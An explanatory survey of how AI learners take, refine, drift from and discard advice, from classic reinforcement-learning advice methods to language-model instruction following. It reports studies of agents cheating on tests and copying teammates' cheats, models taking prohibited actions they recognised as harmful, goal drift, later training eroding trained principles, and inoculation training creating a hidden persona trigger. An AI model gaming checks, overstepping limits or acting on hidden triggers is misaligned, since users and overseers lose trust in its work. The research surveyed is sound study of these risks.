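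How a user describes success can encourage the literal reading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33 percent of them cheated in the first round. Among agents that then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled as rejected. The copying therefore can't all be defended as inference about what the advisor will allow, since a rejection is evidence that the advisor won't allow the cheat.

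Some models can identify the intended reading and still not act on it. In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a model took a harmful action during a task, although it often called the same action harmful when researchers asked about it separately. AISI had seen something similar in earlier cybersecurity tests, where it counted an action as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. No prompt told the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raising concerns about a prohibited action and then taking it. People show a similar pattern in goal neglect, when they can state a rule correctly but don't follow it. A clearer instruction would probably not have helped these models much, because they had already understood the one they were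 given.

### Asking and guessing

A model that doesn't know what the user meant can ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 reports of real software problems. Each agent worked from the full report, from a shortened version missing important details, or from the shortened version with a simulated user it could question. The simulated user was a language model that could answer only from the full report.

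Every model did better when it asked, and success rates rose by up to 74 percent compared with working from the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 percent. However, the researchers required the agents to ask.

In a second experiment, the agents received either a full or a shortened report and had to decide for themselves whether to ask questions. One version of the prompt said only that they could ask if anything was unclear, while another said that asking was critical to success.

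| Model | Prompt | Asked when the report was complete | Didn't ask when details were missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong encouragement | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Neutral | 0% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Strong encouragement | 36% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Neutral | 46% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong encouragement | 93% | 6% |
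| Qwen 3 Coder | Either | 0% | 100% |

Encouragement mostly replaced one kind of mistake with the other for Sonnet 3.5 and Llama. Only Sonnet 4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it programmed well and benefited from asking when required to.

The Claude Sonnet models read through the project first and needed about four questions, all on details they could not find there. When Qwen had to ask, it started immediately and used about six, including some on details it could have found in the code.

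In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to ask better questions by rewarding those that were new, specific to the problem, likely to help and possible for the user to answer. A user can share an error message, for instance, but probably cannot describe the order in which internal components run. A separate coding agent then used the answers.

| Who asked the questions | Average number of questions | Problems solved |
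|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Trained model | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Trained model, without the reward for answerable questions | 2.5 | 24.4% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

The fourth row shows that questions a user can't answer are almost useless. The trained model also seemed to avoid asking them. On one problem where all of GPT-5's questions were unanswerable, the trained model asked none.

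Both studies probably make asking clarifying questions look easier than it is, because their simulated users replied at once and had the complete answer in writing. A real person who wants a dashboard to "look better" may not know what they want until they see a version they dislike, and may not be available when the question arrives.

Guessing has downsides too, but they are harder to measure. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model sorted them, labeling 43.4 percent as overeagerness and 17.2 percent as destructive actions. About 79 percent involved little or no harm, and 3.4 percent involved severe harm. Nobody has verified these reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about an unnecessary question, so the collection cannot show how the downsides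 of guessing compare with those of asking.

In principle, an agent should ask when the expected loss from guessing is greater than the loss from asking. Suppose it is 90 percent sure of its reading and a question would take two minutes of the user's time. If a wrong guess would waste two hours, the expected loss from guessing is 12 minutes, so the agent should ask. If a wrong guess would waste five minutes, the expected loss is 30 seconds, and it should go ahead. But the agent has to estimate its own chance of being wrong, and most of the models in *Ambig-SWE* could not reliably tell a complete report from one with important parts missing.

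An agent can also reduce both problems by looking for the answer on its own, stating its assumptions, or starting with steps it can undo. Brainstormer asked the user only after its own attempts to fill in the details had failed. That was reasonable for a program that only suggested plans, because a person could reject a bad one before anyone acted on it. An agent that is about to delete a file from a shared store should ask sooner.

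## How later training changes what the advice means

A learner that starts with the intended reading of its advice may not keep it. RATLE inserted advice into a neural network and then continued training the network, which Maclin and Shavlik wrote "further integrates and refines the advice". Refinement is any change that training makes to advice a learner has already taken in. Training changes the advice in whatever way improves a score, which the advisor usually did not write and which may leave out things the advisor cares about. Drift is refinement that moves the learner's behavior away from what the advisor meant.

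### When "near" grows from two squares to five

Suppose an advisor tells a game-playing agent to retreat when an enemy is near, and a programmer sets "near" at two squares to begin with. The agent loses 20 points if an enemy captures it and 1 point for each retreat. With made-up numbers, the average losses per game might be:

| "Near" means within | Chance of capture | Loss from capture | Loss from retreats | Total loss |
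|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 squares | 40% | 8.0 | 1 | 9.0 |
| 3 squares | 25% | 5.0 | 2 | 7.0 |
| 4 squares | 12% | 2.4 | 3 | 5.4 |
| 5 squares | 4% | 0.8 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 6 squares | 3% | 0.6 | 5 | 5.6 |

Training would move the boundary from two squares to five, where the total loss is smallest. Whether the advice still means the same thing depends on the advisor.

The advisor may have chosen two squares because they believed that enemies move slowly. In that case, training has corrected an error in the advice, since enemies actually move fast. Or the advisor may have said only "near", meaning close enough to catch the agent, and the programmer guessed two squares. Training has then made a vague term more precise, as the advisor would wish.

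But the advisor may have wanted the agent to guard a treasure and retreat only at the last moment. The score doesn't count the treasure, so the agent now abandons it whenever an enemy comes within five squares. In that case, the meaning of "near" has drifted toward "in view". The table is the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from the score which of them has occurred.

Some designs keep the definitions of terms fixed. In Fürnkranz and colleagues' Hearts program, reward changed how much each piece of advice counted but not which cards it recommended. The terms therefore keep their meaning, but training can't improve a poor definition.

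### Evolving the definitions

Diana Gordon and Devika Subramanian let training change the definitions too. Their program, described in Informatica's *Multistrategy Learning* (1993), compiled advice into rules and then refined them with a genetic algorithm. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones more often, and varies the copies by combining them and changing them at random.

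In one test, a simulated agent had to escape from a pursuer that was faster but less agile. The advice was to slow the pursuer if it was moving fast and to avoid it if it was moving slowly. The program worked backward from these goals, using general rules about movement, until it reached turns the agent could make. The plan for a fast pursuer was to head toward it and turn hard at close range. The pursuer would then turn hard too, which permanently reduced its speed.

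"High", "low" and "close" still needed numbers, so the program gave them default ranges. In one rule, a high speed was 700 to 1,000 and a close distance was 0 to 750. The genetic algorithm then evolved 100 sets of rules over 100 generations. It could move the ranges, make conditions broader or narrower, and change the rules in other ways. The agent earned full payoff for escaping and partial payoff for lasting longer before capture.

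Refinement doubled the success rate of the compiled advice in about ten generations. Populations that started with the advice reached a 60 percent success rate 3.5 times as fast as those that started by acting at random, but after 65 generations the difference was no longer significant. In a second test, where the agent had to steer around obstacles to a target, the advised populations held at least 99 percent success after 80 generations, while the others had not passed 97 percent after 100.

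The advice was clearly a good starting point, but these figures don't show whether the final rules still expressed it. In the escape test, both populations may have ended up making the pursuer turn, or the advised one may have replaced that trick with something else. Gordon and Subramanian measured success and speed of learning, and do not report showing the refined rules to the person who gave the advice.

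### Reading the rules back out

Checking refined rules is harder when they are stored as network weights. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, described a way to turn a trained KBANN network back into rules. Their method, MofN, looks for rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions are true". It works as follows:

1. Group the links into each unit by weight, and give every link in a group the group's average weight.
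2. Remove groups that make no difference to whether the unit is active.
3. Keep the remaining weights fixed and retrain the thresholds.
4. Write each unit as a rule, and simplify the rule where possible.

Suppose a unit has a threshold of 11, four weak links with weights of about 1.1 and three strong links with weights of about 6.1. One strong link and all four weak ones add up to 10.5, which is too little. Two strong links alone add up to 12.2, which is enough. The weak links therefore never matter, and the rule is "at least two of the three conditions with strong links".

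Towell and Shavlik tested MofN on the two DNA problems they had used for KBANN. On promoters, the extracted rules were about as accurate as the networks and significantly more accurate than rules from four other methods. On splice junctions, the extracted rules were slightly more accurate than the networks, probably because removing weak links also removed accidental patterns in the training data.

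MofN also produced compact rules. For promoters, it reduced a network of about 3,000 links to nine rules, compared with 14 in the original set. A method that searched for every sufficient combination of links produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions.

Short rules can still be hard to read. One of the nine takes 3.8 times the number of letters that match a DNA pattern, adds 3.0 times the matches to a second pattern, subtracts 3.0 times the matches to a third, and checks whether the result is more than 10. Towell and Shavlik called the rules "somewhat murky" but far easier to understand than the network. They based this judgment on counts of rules and conditions and on their own reading, and did not report asking biologists.

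The method has a more serious weakness for detecting drift, because someone who read the rules would learn what the network did well but very little about its mistakes. The promoter rules gave the same answer as the network on 99 percent of the training examples, and the splice-junction rules did so on 93 percent. But on the examples that the network got wrong, the promoter rules agreed with it only 10 percent of the time, and the splice-junction rules only 31 percent.

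The promoter rules changed in two main ways. The patterns no longer require every letter to match, which looks like a correction. The new rules also drop the requirement about the molecule's shape. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that the biological theory behind the requirement gave those parts of the DNA too much importance. A program that refined rules without a neural network also dropped the requirement. However, the training score measured only how well the network distinguished promoters from other sequences. A condition can be true of promoters without being needed to distinguish them, so a biologist who had included it to explain how promoters work might not accept its removal.

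### When a unit keeps its name but not its meaning

MofN labels each extracted rule with the name its unit had before training. This assumes the unit still stands for the same thing after training. Towell and Shavlik inspected their trained networks and found that the units' meanings were usually stable, but they cited earlier work suggesting that this might not be true in general.

Towell and Shavlik also explained how training can change a unit's meaning. If a network needs a concept that it has no unit for, training may adapt an existing unit to represent it. In the treasure game, a network that needed "in view" might adapt its unit for "near", and the extracted rule would still contain the word "near". They suggested that the system should at least flag rules whose units had changed a lot, so that a person could review them.

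In one set of experiments, researchers took the correct rules for two artificial problems, damaged them in various ways, and trained networks built from the damaged versions. On the easier problem, MofN recovered the original rules in four of five cases. On the harder one, seven of the 15 kinds of damage left the network unable to learn even its training examples, although none of the damage was severe. Refinement can thus restore an intended meaning, but not reliably, and with real advice there are no known correct rules to check the result against.

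### Instructions that fade during a conversation

Even without further training, an instruction to a language model can lose its effect as more text follows it in the conversation.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measured this in simulated conversations of 50 turns. It tested 11 models on instructions that real users had given chatbots, such as to be snarky or to avoid pronouns. A response counted as accurate only if it followed every instruction in force. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first turn and the last.

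| Instructions | Average of all models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |

The last row partly reflects a harder task, since models had one instruction to follow at the start and three at the end. But accuracy also fell in the first two rows, where the instructions stayed the same. When a new instruction replaced an old one, accuracy returned to its original level and then usually fell faster than before. So the models could evidently still follow recent instructions late in a conversation. Most of the models were fairly small, and the best was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so the figures probably overstate the problem for the leading models of late 2026.

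*DIAL* (2026) attributes the decline to a model paying less attention to an instruction as the conversation grows. The method it describes pushes a model toward a chosen concept with every piece of text the model writes, but its effect also weakened over ten turns. Training on longer texts raised the score at the tenth turn from 0.75 to at least 1.33.

Agents can also lose track of a goal while they work. Arike and colleagues (2025) called this goal drift and found it in every agent they tested. In their simulation, a stock-trading agent is told to pursue either profit or low emissions, while messages and news push it toward the other goal.

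A year later, most newer models did much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximize profit for 30 steps and measured the share of money in the wrong stocks. Of the eight models, only the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, drifted noticeably. The researchers then had the other models take over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal. A record of earlier actions can therefore affect a model the way an instruction does, even when it contradicts the actual instruction.

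Some of this apparent drift came from the prompt's wording. GPT-5-mini returned fully to the goal only when the prompt explicitly required it to use the whole budget, including stocks it already held. With a vaguer prompt, it may have reasonably interpreted the goal as applying only to new purchases. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) adds another factor, how well an instruction fits the model's existing values.

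### Trained principles under a new reward

Later training can weaken principles that a company has trained into a model's weights. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models that researchers first trained to follow a written constitution and then trained with rewards for breaking it. One kind of reward was for answering harmful requests, and the other was for cheating on programming tasks.

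The first stage of training worked, and some of its effects survived the second, but the models still learned the behavior that the new rewards favored. When they answered harmful requests, they also used more motivated reasoning to justify answering. The researchers chose rewards that directly opposed the constitution, so the result shows that later training can erode a model's principles but doesn't measure how much ordinary training does so.

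Later training can erase a principle even when the new reward doesn't oppose it. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), small simulated learners first learned rules of conduct from people and then trained in an environment that rewarded only finishing the task. The learners went from breaking the rules less than 1 percent of the time to more than 99 percent after meeting each situation five times under the new reward.

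Networks that also kept training on all their earlier experience, a technique called replay, hardly ever broke the rules. But replay also preserves bad habits, so when the task-only training came first, these networks still broke the rules about 10 percent of the time after ten times as much training with people. These learners are far simpler than language models, so the speed of the change may differ in language models.

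### How an instruction changes what training teaches

A model can learn different things from the same examples depending on the instructions in its training prompts. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. Normally, a model would pick up both habits. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and left it out afterward, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They explain that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

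Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used the method against reward hacking in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model on programs written to pass one visible test without solving the problem. When the training prompts asked for that kind of program, the model later wrote correct programs more often and cheated less than a model trained without that request. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the content of the request mattered.

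The exact wording also mattered. In another experiment, the researchers tried to stop a model from learning to agree with users who were wrong. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked fairly well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective, a difference few people would expect.

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for its own models. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found it substantially reduced emergent misalignment in that setting. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model that has learned one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as reward hacking, to misbehave in unrelated situations.

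Dubiński and colleagues found that the method can also hide the problem. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that tended to make it take on the persona of Hitler, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a prompt, but nearly always did when given the training instruction. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters, because training had turned the instruction's words into a trigger that worked even in a prompt with the opposite meaning.

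The results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers. Training a model on its own answers, as reinforcement learning does, also reduced the problem for some models. The experiments did not use reinforcement learning, so they show a risk in Anthropic's method but do not measure how large it is.

### Keeping the advisor's meaning

One remedy is to penalize the learner for moving away from the advice. Training then maximizes

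score − λ × distance from the original advice

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For language models, the distance is often the KL divergence from the original model. In the game with the treasure, a penalty of 1 point for each square that "near" moves would make four squares the best choice, with a total loss of 7.4. A penalty of 3 points would keep it at two. But the penalty would hold back a correction just as much as a harmful change, because both move the boundary by the same distance.

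A related approach is to reward the model for following the advice as well as for doing the task. *It's Just a Small Weapon* reports that continuing to reward adherence to the constitution slowed the erosion in one version of the training on harmful requests, but did not reduce cheating on programming tasks.

Developers can also test the model against the written advice again after each round of training. These tests need to cover situations like those in training, because a model can seem fine on standard questions and still misbehave in those situations. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent ordinary conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of standard test questions, but to 25 percent when the prompt asked it to put its answer in a code template.

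Tests against the text can't settle what a vague word should mean, so someone has to take the changed rule back to the advisor. TEIRESIAS translated new rules into English for the expert to approve, and an expert could have reviewed MofN's refined rules in the same way. In the game, someone would ask the advisor whether the agent should now retreat at five squares instead of two. An advisor who cared about the treasure would say no, and could then explain what the score had left out. A language model has no single rule to print, but developers could show the advisor cases in which its behavior has changed since the last round of training.

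## What happens when the advice is wrong

An advisor may approve a rule that is wrong. An advisor who wrongly believes that enemies move slowly may insist that an agent retreat only when an enemy is two squares away, and the agent will keep getting captured. Researchers in reinforcement learning have built several kinds of learner that accept advice but can recover when it is wrong. All of them use reward to detect the mistake, but they differ in where they put the advice, which affects how long recovery takes and what anyone can guarantee about the result.

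### Advice as a starting point

RATLE builds advice into a neural network and lets later training adjust it. Nandivada describes the aim as to "wash-out" poor advice. However, Maclin and Shavlik state their main result for learners "given good advice", so we can infer little from it about how long poor advice takes to wash out.

How long a learner takes to recover from bad advice probably depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a learner has six actions. It takes the one with the highest Q-value 97.5 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random. Each time it tries an action, its estimate moves a tenth of the way toward the true value. If bad advice raises the estimate for a worthless action from 0 to 2, and the best alternative is worth 1, the learner will take the worthless action seven times before its estimate falls below 1.

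Now suppose a bad warning lowers the learner's estimate for the best action from 2 to 0. The learner again needs seven tries to correct the estimate, but it now takes that action only at random, about once in 240 visits to the situation, so the correction takes about 1,700 visits. A neural network can speed this up by generalizing from similar situations, but a bad warning still tends to keep the learner from trying the action and discovering that the warning was wrong.

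*Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (2021) measured recovery from a bad advisor in a one-against-one game. The more influence the advisor had at the start, the longer the learner took to recover. With high initial influence, the learner's cumulative performance after 300,000 games was still worse than that of a learner with no advisor. Cumulative performance includes the early losses, so the learner may have been playing well by then but not yet have made up for them.

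Advice can do harm even when it isn't hostile. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" made learning significantly worse in a simple game without threats. A learner that asked for advice only when uncertain did better, and when stacking blocks, it earned more reward than a learner without advice.

### Advice as a soft constraint

A learner can also keep the advice separate from its experience and weigh one against the other. Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues did this in *Giving Advice about Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners Via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression* (2005), using BreakAway, a simulated soccer game in which two attackers try to score against a goalie. One piece of advice was to prefer shooting to passing when the player is within 15 meters of the goal's center and the goalie is at least 25 degrees off the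 player's line to it.

In an earlier version of the method, the advisor had to state a Q-value, for example that shooting is worth at least 1. Few people could choose that number sensibly. The new version needs only a preference, which it turns into a constraint that applies whenever the advice does:

Q(preferred) − Q(other) + ζ ≥ β

Here β is the margin by which the preferred action should win. The slack variable ζ, which cannot be negative, measures how far the learner falls short of that margin. The learner chooses its Q-values to minimize

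model size + C × data misfit + μ × advice misfit

Data misfit is the disagreement between the Q-values and the learner's experience, and advice misfit is the total slack. C and μ set the penalty for each. (The advice covers infinitely many positions on the field, so the method replaces each rule with a short list of equations, which have some slack of their own.)

Suppose β is 0.1, but in the learner's experience shooting is worth 0.3 less than passing in the situations the advice covers. The learner can either accept a slack of 0.4 or contradict its experience by raising its estimate for shooting by 0.4. Maclin and colleagues set the data penalty at 100 times the average error, and the penalty on the slack, ζ, also started at 100. If a tenth of the shooting examples come from these situations, contradicting them adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 4 to the total penalty, while the slack adds 100 × 0.4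 = 40, so the learner follows the advice.

The advice penalty is multiplied by e^(−games/2500), so it shrinks as the learner plays. After about 5,800 games, the slack adds less than 4, and the learner abandons the advice. If the learner's experience had matched the advice, the shrinking penalty would have made no difference.

After 25,000 games, players with preference advice scored significantly better than both players without advice and players with advice about Q-values. By then the penalty had shrunk to less than 0.01% of its original size, so the advantage presumably came from what the players had learned in their better early games. The two kinds of advice also differed somewhat in content, so their form may not explain the whole difference in scores.

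Maclin and colleagues did not test bad advice, but Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues (2009) did in *Transfer Learning via Advice Taking*. Their BreakAway players received passing rules that a program had learned in keepaway, plus some advice from a person. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the person's advice, telling players to pass backward and to shoot from far away at a narrow angle. The players no longer learned significantly faster than players without advice, but they never did worse.

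This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the passing rules from keepaway were still in place and may have offset some of the harm. The experiment also doesn't guarantee the same result in other settings, since a large enough penalty that never shrank would make the learner follow bad advice indefinitely.

Good advice may also have only a temporary effect. In *Advice Taking and Transfer Learning*, Torrey, Walker and colleagues (2008) gave players correct advice about when to shoot. These players scored more often than players without the advice until about 1,750 games, after which the difference was no longer significant.

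### Advice as extra reward

An advisor can instead give the learner extra reward for doing as advised. This is risky because the learner may find a way to collect the extra reward without doing the task. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a simulated bicycle rider that they rewarded for progress toward a goal but did not penalize for moving away. The rider learned to ride in circles near the start.

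Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem, which they described in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The advisor gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for situations that seem more promising. When the learner moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The learner gains by moving to a higher potential and pays the gain back when it leaves. Suppose an advisor wrongly thinks that a dead end in a maze is promising and gives it a potential of 10. The start has a potential of 1, the corridor 3 and the exit 0. With γ at 1, the extra rewards on two routes are:

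| Route | Extra rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start, corridor, exit | +2, −3 | −1 |
| Start, dead end, start, corridor, exit | +9, −9, +2, −3 | −1 |

The detour gains nothing overall, so the ordinary reward still determines which route is better. This holds for any γ if the learner discounts the extra rewards in the usual way. The potentials in between cancel, so every route that reaches the exit gets a total extra reward of −Φ(start), as long as the exit has a potential of 0.

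The best policy is therefore the same with or without the extra reward, however bad the potentials are. But the learner may still waste a lot of time in the dead end before it finds that policy. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that this kind of extra reward has the same effect on a Q-learner as adding the potentials to its initial Q-values, so it is another way to use advice as a starting point.

Potentials describe situations, while people often give advice about actions. In *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003), Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan gave each action in each situation its own potential:

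F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

With this extra reward, the learner's estimates approach Q − Φ instead of Q, so it has to add Φ back when it chooses an action. Suppose that in Hearts a club lead is worth −2 and a diamond lead −1, but an advisor wrongly gives the club a potential of 3 and the diamond 0. Before any learning, both estimates are 0, so adding the potentials gives 3 and 0, and the learner leads the club. After enough games, the estimates are −5 and −1. Adding the potentials now gives −2 and −1, so the learner leads the diamond.

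Without that last step, the method could lead the learner to act against good advice. If the advisor had correctly given the diamond a potential of 3 and the club 0, the learned estimates would be −4 for the diamond and −2 for the club, so the learner would lead the club.

Slightly wrong advice can be harder to discard than terrible advice. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested methods for learning when to rely on advice. In one experiment, adversarial advice rewarded moves in exactly the wrong directions, and the new methods quickly learned to ignore it. "Friendly" advice led to a goal worth 5 points that was easier to reach than the best one. A simpler method, which mostly repeated whatever had worked best so far, handled the adversarial advice well but did poorly with the friendly advice because following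 it soon brought some reward.

### Advice as guidance for exploration

A learner can also use advice only to decide what to try first. *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, modifies R-MAX, an algorithm that learns how its environment works and then calculates the best policy. Ordinary R-MAX heads for the nearest action it has not yet tried often enough. The modified version prefers untried actions that seem likely to fulfill the advice.

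The advisor writes in linear temporal logic, which can express order and time. The advice might be to get the key and then go to the door, always avoiding nails. The program converts this into small diagrams that track how much of the advice the learner has fulfilled. It also needs a rough guide to fulfilling the rest, which in the experiments was the distance to an object in squares, ignoring walls.

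The guarantee holds because the learner eventually tries everything. Advice changes the order in which the learner tries actions but rules none out, so the learner ends up with the same knowledge whether the advice was good or bad. If the results of actions don't vary at random, it can then calculate the best policy exactly. Toro Icarte and colleagues originally stated that the policy would also be nearly optimal when results do vary at random. A longer version, *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), proves only the case without randomness and leaves the other for further work.

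The researchers tested the guarantee with advice to visit every nail, even though each nail carried a 10-point penalty. The learner first found a policy that followed the advice, then slowly moved to the best one. With correct advice to get the key and go to the door, the learner found a good policy quickly but took longer to reach the best one than it would have without advice, because it explored promising places first and later had to go back to the others it had skipped.

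On harder maps with four rooms, a learner without advice never reached the last door in 50,000 steps. Advice about keys and doors was not enough, because the learner kept falling into holes. It did best when it was also told to avoid nails and holes.

But a guarantee that depends on trying everything has a serious drawback outside a simulation. The learner tries actions that go against the advice once no others are left. Given enough time, even a learner correctly advised to avoid holes will step into every hole it can reach to check whether the advice was right.

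### Advice as uncertain evidence

Unlike the methods described so far, *Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, accounts for how reliable the advisor is. In its system, Advise, a teacher watches the learner and sometimes labels an action "right" or "wrong". Advise treats each label as evidence about which action is best, instead of converting it into a reward.

Let C be the probability that a label is correct, and let Δ be the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is a good one is then

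C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If C is 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 0.8, and two give 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. One "right" and one "wrong" cancel out and give 0.5. If C is 0.5, the labels are no better than coin flips, and the probability is always 0.5. A teacher who is usually wrong is still informative, because with C at 0.2, a "right" label lowers the probability to 0.2.

Advise then multiplies this evidence by what the learner has concluded from its own experience. Suppose one of two actions has two "right" labels, which give it a probability of 0.94 of being the best, while experience gives it a probability of only 0.3. The products are 0.94 × 0.3 = 0.28 for that action and 0.06 × 0.7 = 0.04 for the other. After rescaling these to add up to 1, the learner picks the labeled action with a probability of 0.87, though more experience could reverse this preference.

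Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of *Pac-Man* and *Frogger* with a simulated teacher. They measured how much the labels improved the total reward, as a share of the maximum possible. With a correct label after every action, the improvement was 77 percent in *Pac-Man* and 45 percent in *Frogger*. When the teacher labeled half the actions and was right 80 percent of the time, the improvement fell to 13 percent in *Pac-Man* and 22 percent in *Frogger*. Advise was still the best of four methods in *Frogger*, but a method that added a bonus to approved actions did better in *Pac-Man*.

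In principle, enough labels will identify the best action as long as C is not 0.5 and the learner has roughly the right value for it. If the learner assumes 0.8 but the teacher is right only 20 percent of the time, each additional label tends to make it more confident in the wrong action. Once a bad action has five more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the formula gives it a probability of 0.999. Only the learner's own rewards could then correct the error.

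### When no reward can overrule the advice

All these methods need a reward that the learner can trust more than the advisor. Language model agents often have no such reward while they work. If a user asks an agent to write a letter, it gets no score afterward showing that the letter was a bad idea, so it has to recognize the mistake from what it already knows.

Models have often followed wrong advice even when they had the knowledge to recognize the error. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write misleading medical advice based on an obvious error. In one request, they said that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead. Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, and the researchers had first checked that the models could match the brand names to the drugs. OpenAI's GPT models complied every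 time, and the most resistant model, a version of Llama, complied 42 percent of the time.

Simple changes helped a great deal. When told in the prompt that they could refuse and reminded to recall the relevant facts first, the best GPT models refused and gave the correct reason in 94 percent of cases. Fine-tuning two of the models on examples of refusals raised their refusal rates to 99 or 100 percent on new topics. The models had evidently known enough to object but treated the request as something to carry out. All five models are now old, so the original rates probably overstate the problem in current ones.

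A mistake can also be one detail in an otherwise reasonable request. Omar and colleagues (2025) gave six models 300 descriptions of patients, each containing one invented test, sign or disease. The models accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 50 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the model and the settings. A warning in the prompt reduced the average rate from 66 to 44 percent. The warning may have helped less here than with the drug names because no known fact contradicts an invented disease.

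AI developers also try to limit the damage by ranking instructions by source. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, followed by instructions from an application's developer, then those from the user, and finally text that the model reads through its tools. An agent should treat instructions it finds in a web page or file as information, not commands, since anyone could have planted them there.

Training a model to respect such a ranking has proved difficult. *IHEval* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, contains 3,538 examples in which instructions from different sources either agree or conflict. All the models they tested did much worse when the instructions conflicted, and the best open-weight model resolved only 48 percent of the conflicts correctly. OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes a set of training tasks in which instructions conflict and a short program can check the model's answers.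 Training GPT-5 mini on these tasks raised its average score on 16 tests from 84.1 to 94.1 percent.

But a ranking only determines whose instruction the model follows. If a developer's instructions contain an outdated dose for a medicine and a user points out the error, a model that follows the ranking strictly is more likely to give the wrong dose than one that doesn't. A ranking works like a fixed value of C for each source, without the rewards that could show the value was wrong.

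Another approach is to make it easy for the advisor to correct mistakes. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) describes a learner that replaces old advice with any new advice that contradicts it. This needs no reward and suits conversations with language models, but it depends on the person noticing the mistake in time.

### Discarding good advice

When the reward leaves out the reason for the advice, as it did for the agent guarding the treasure, a learner that can discard bad advice may discard good advice too. If a coach tells the BreakAway attackers to pass before shooting so that both get practice, and passing first leads to fewer goals, the learner will drop the advice as the penalty shrinks.

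The other guarantees have the same effect. Potential-based rewards cancel out both when the advice was mistaken and when it was about something the reward left out. Toro Icarte and colleagues' learner will calculate a policy that ignores the advice if that earns more reward.

An advisor can prevent this by making some advice a hard constraint, which the learner may never violate, or by adding what matters to the reward. A hard constraint would keep a robot away from holes during and after training. But Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a mistaken constraint may rule out the best policy, which the learner then can't recover however much experience it gets. Someone therefore has to decide which advice the learner may overrule. The wording seldom makes this clear, since "avoid the nails" could be a tip for scoring well or a rule that protects the robot's wheels.
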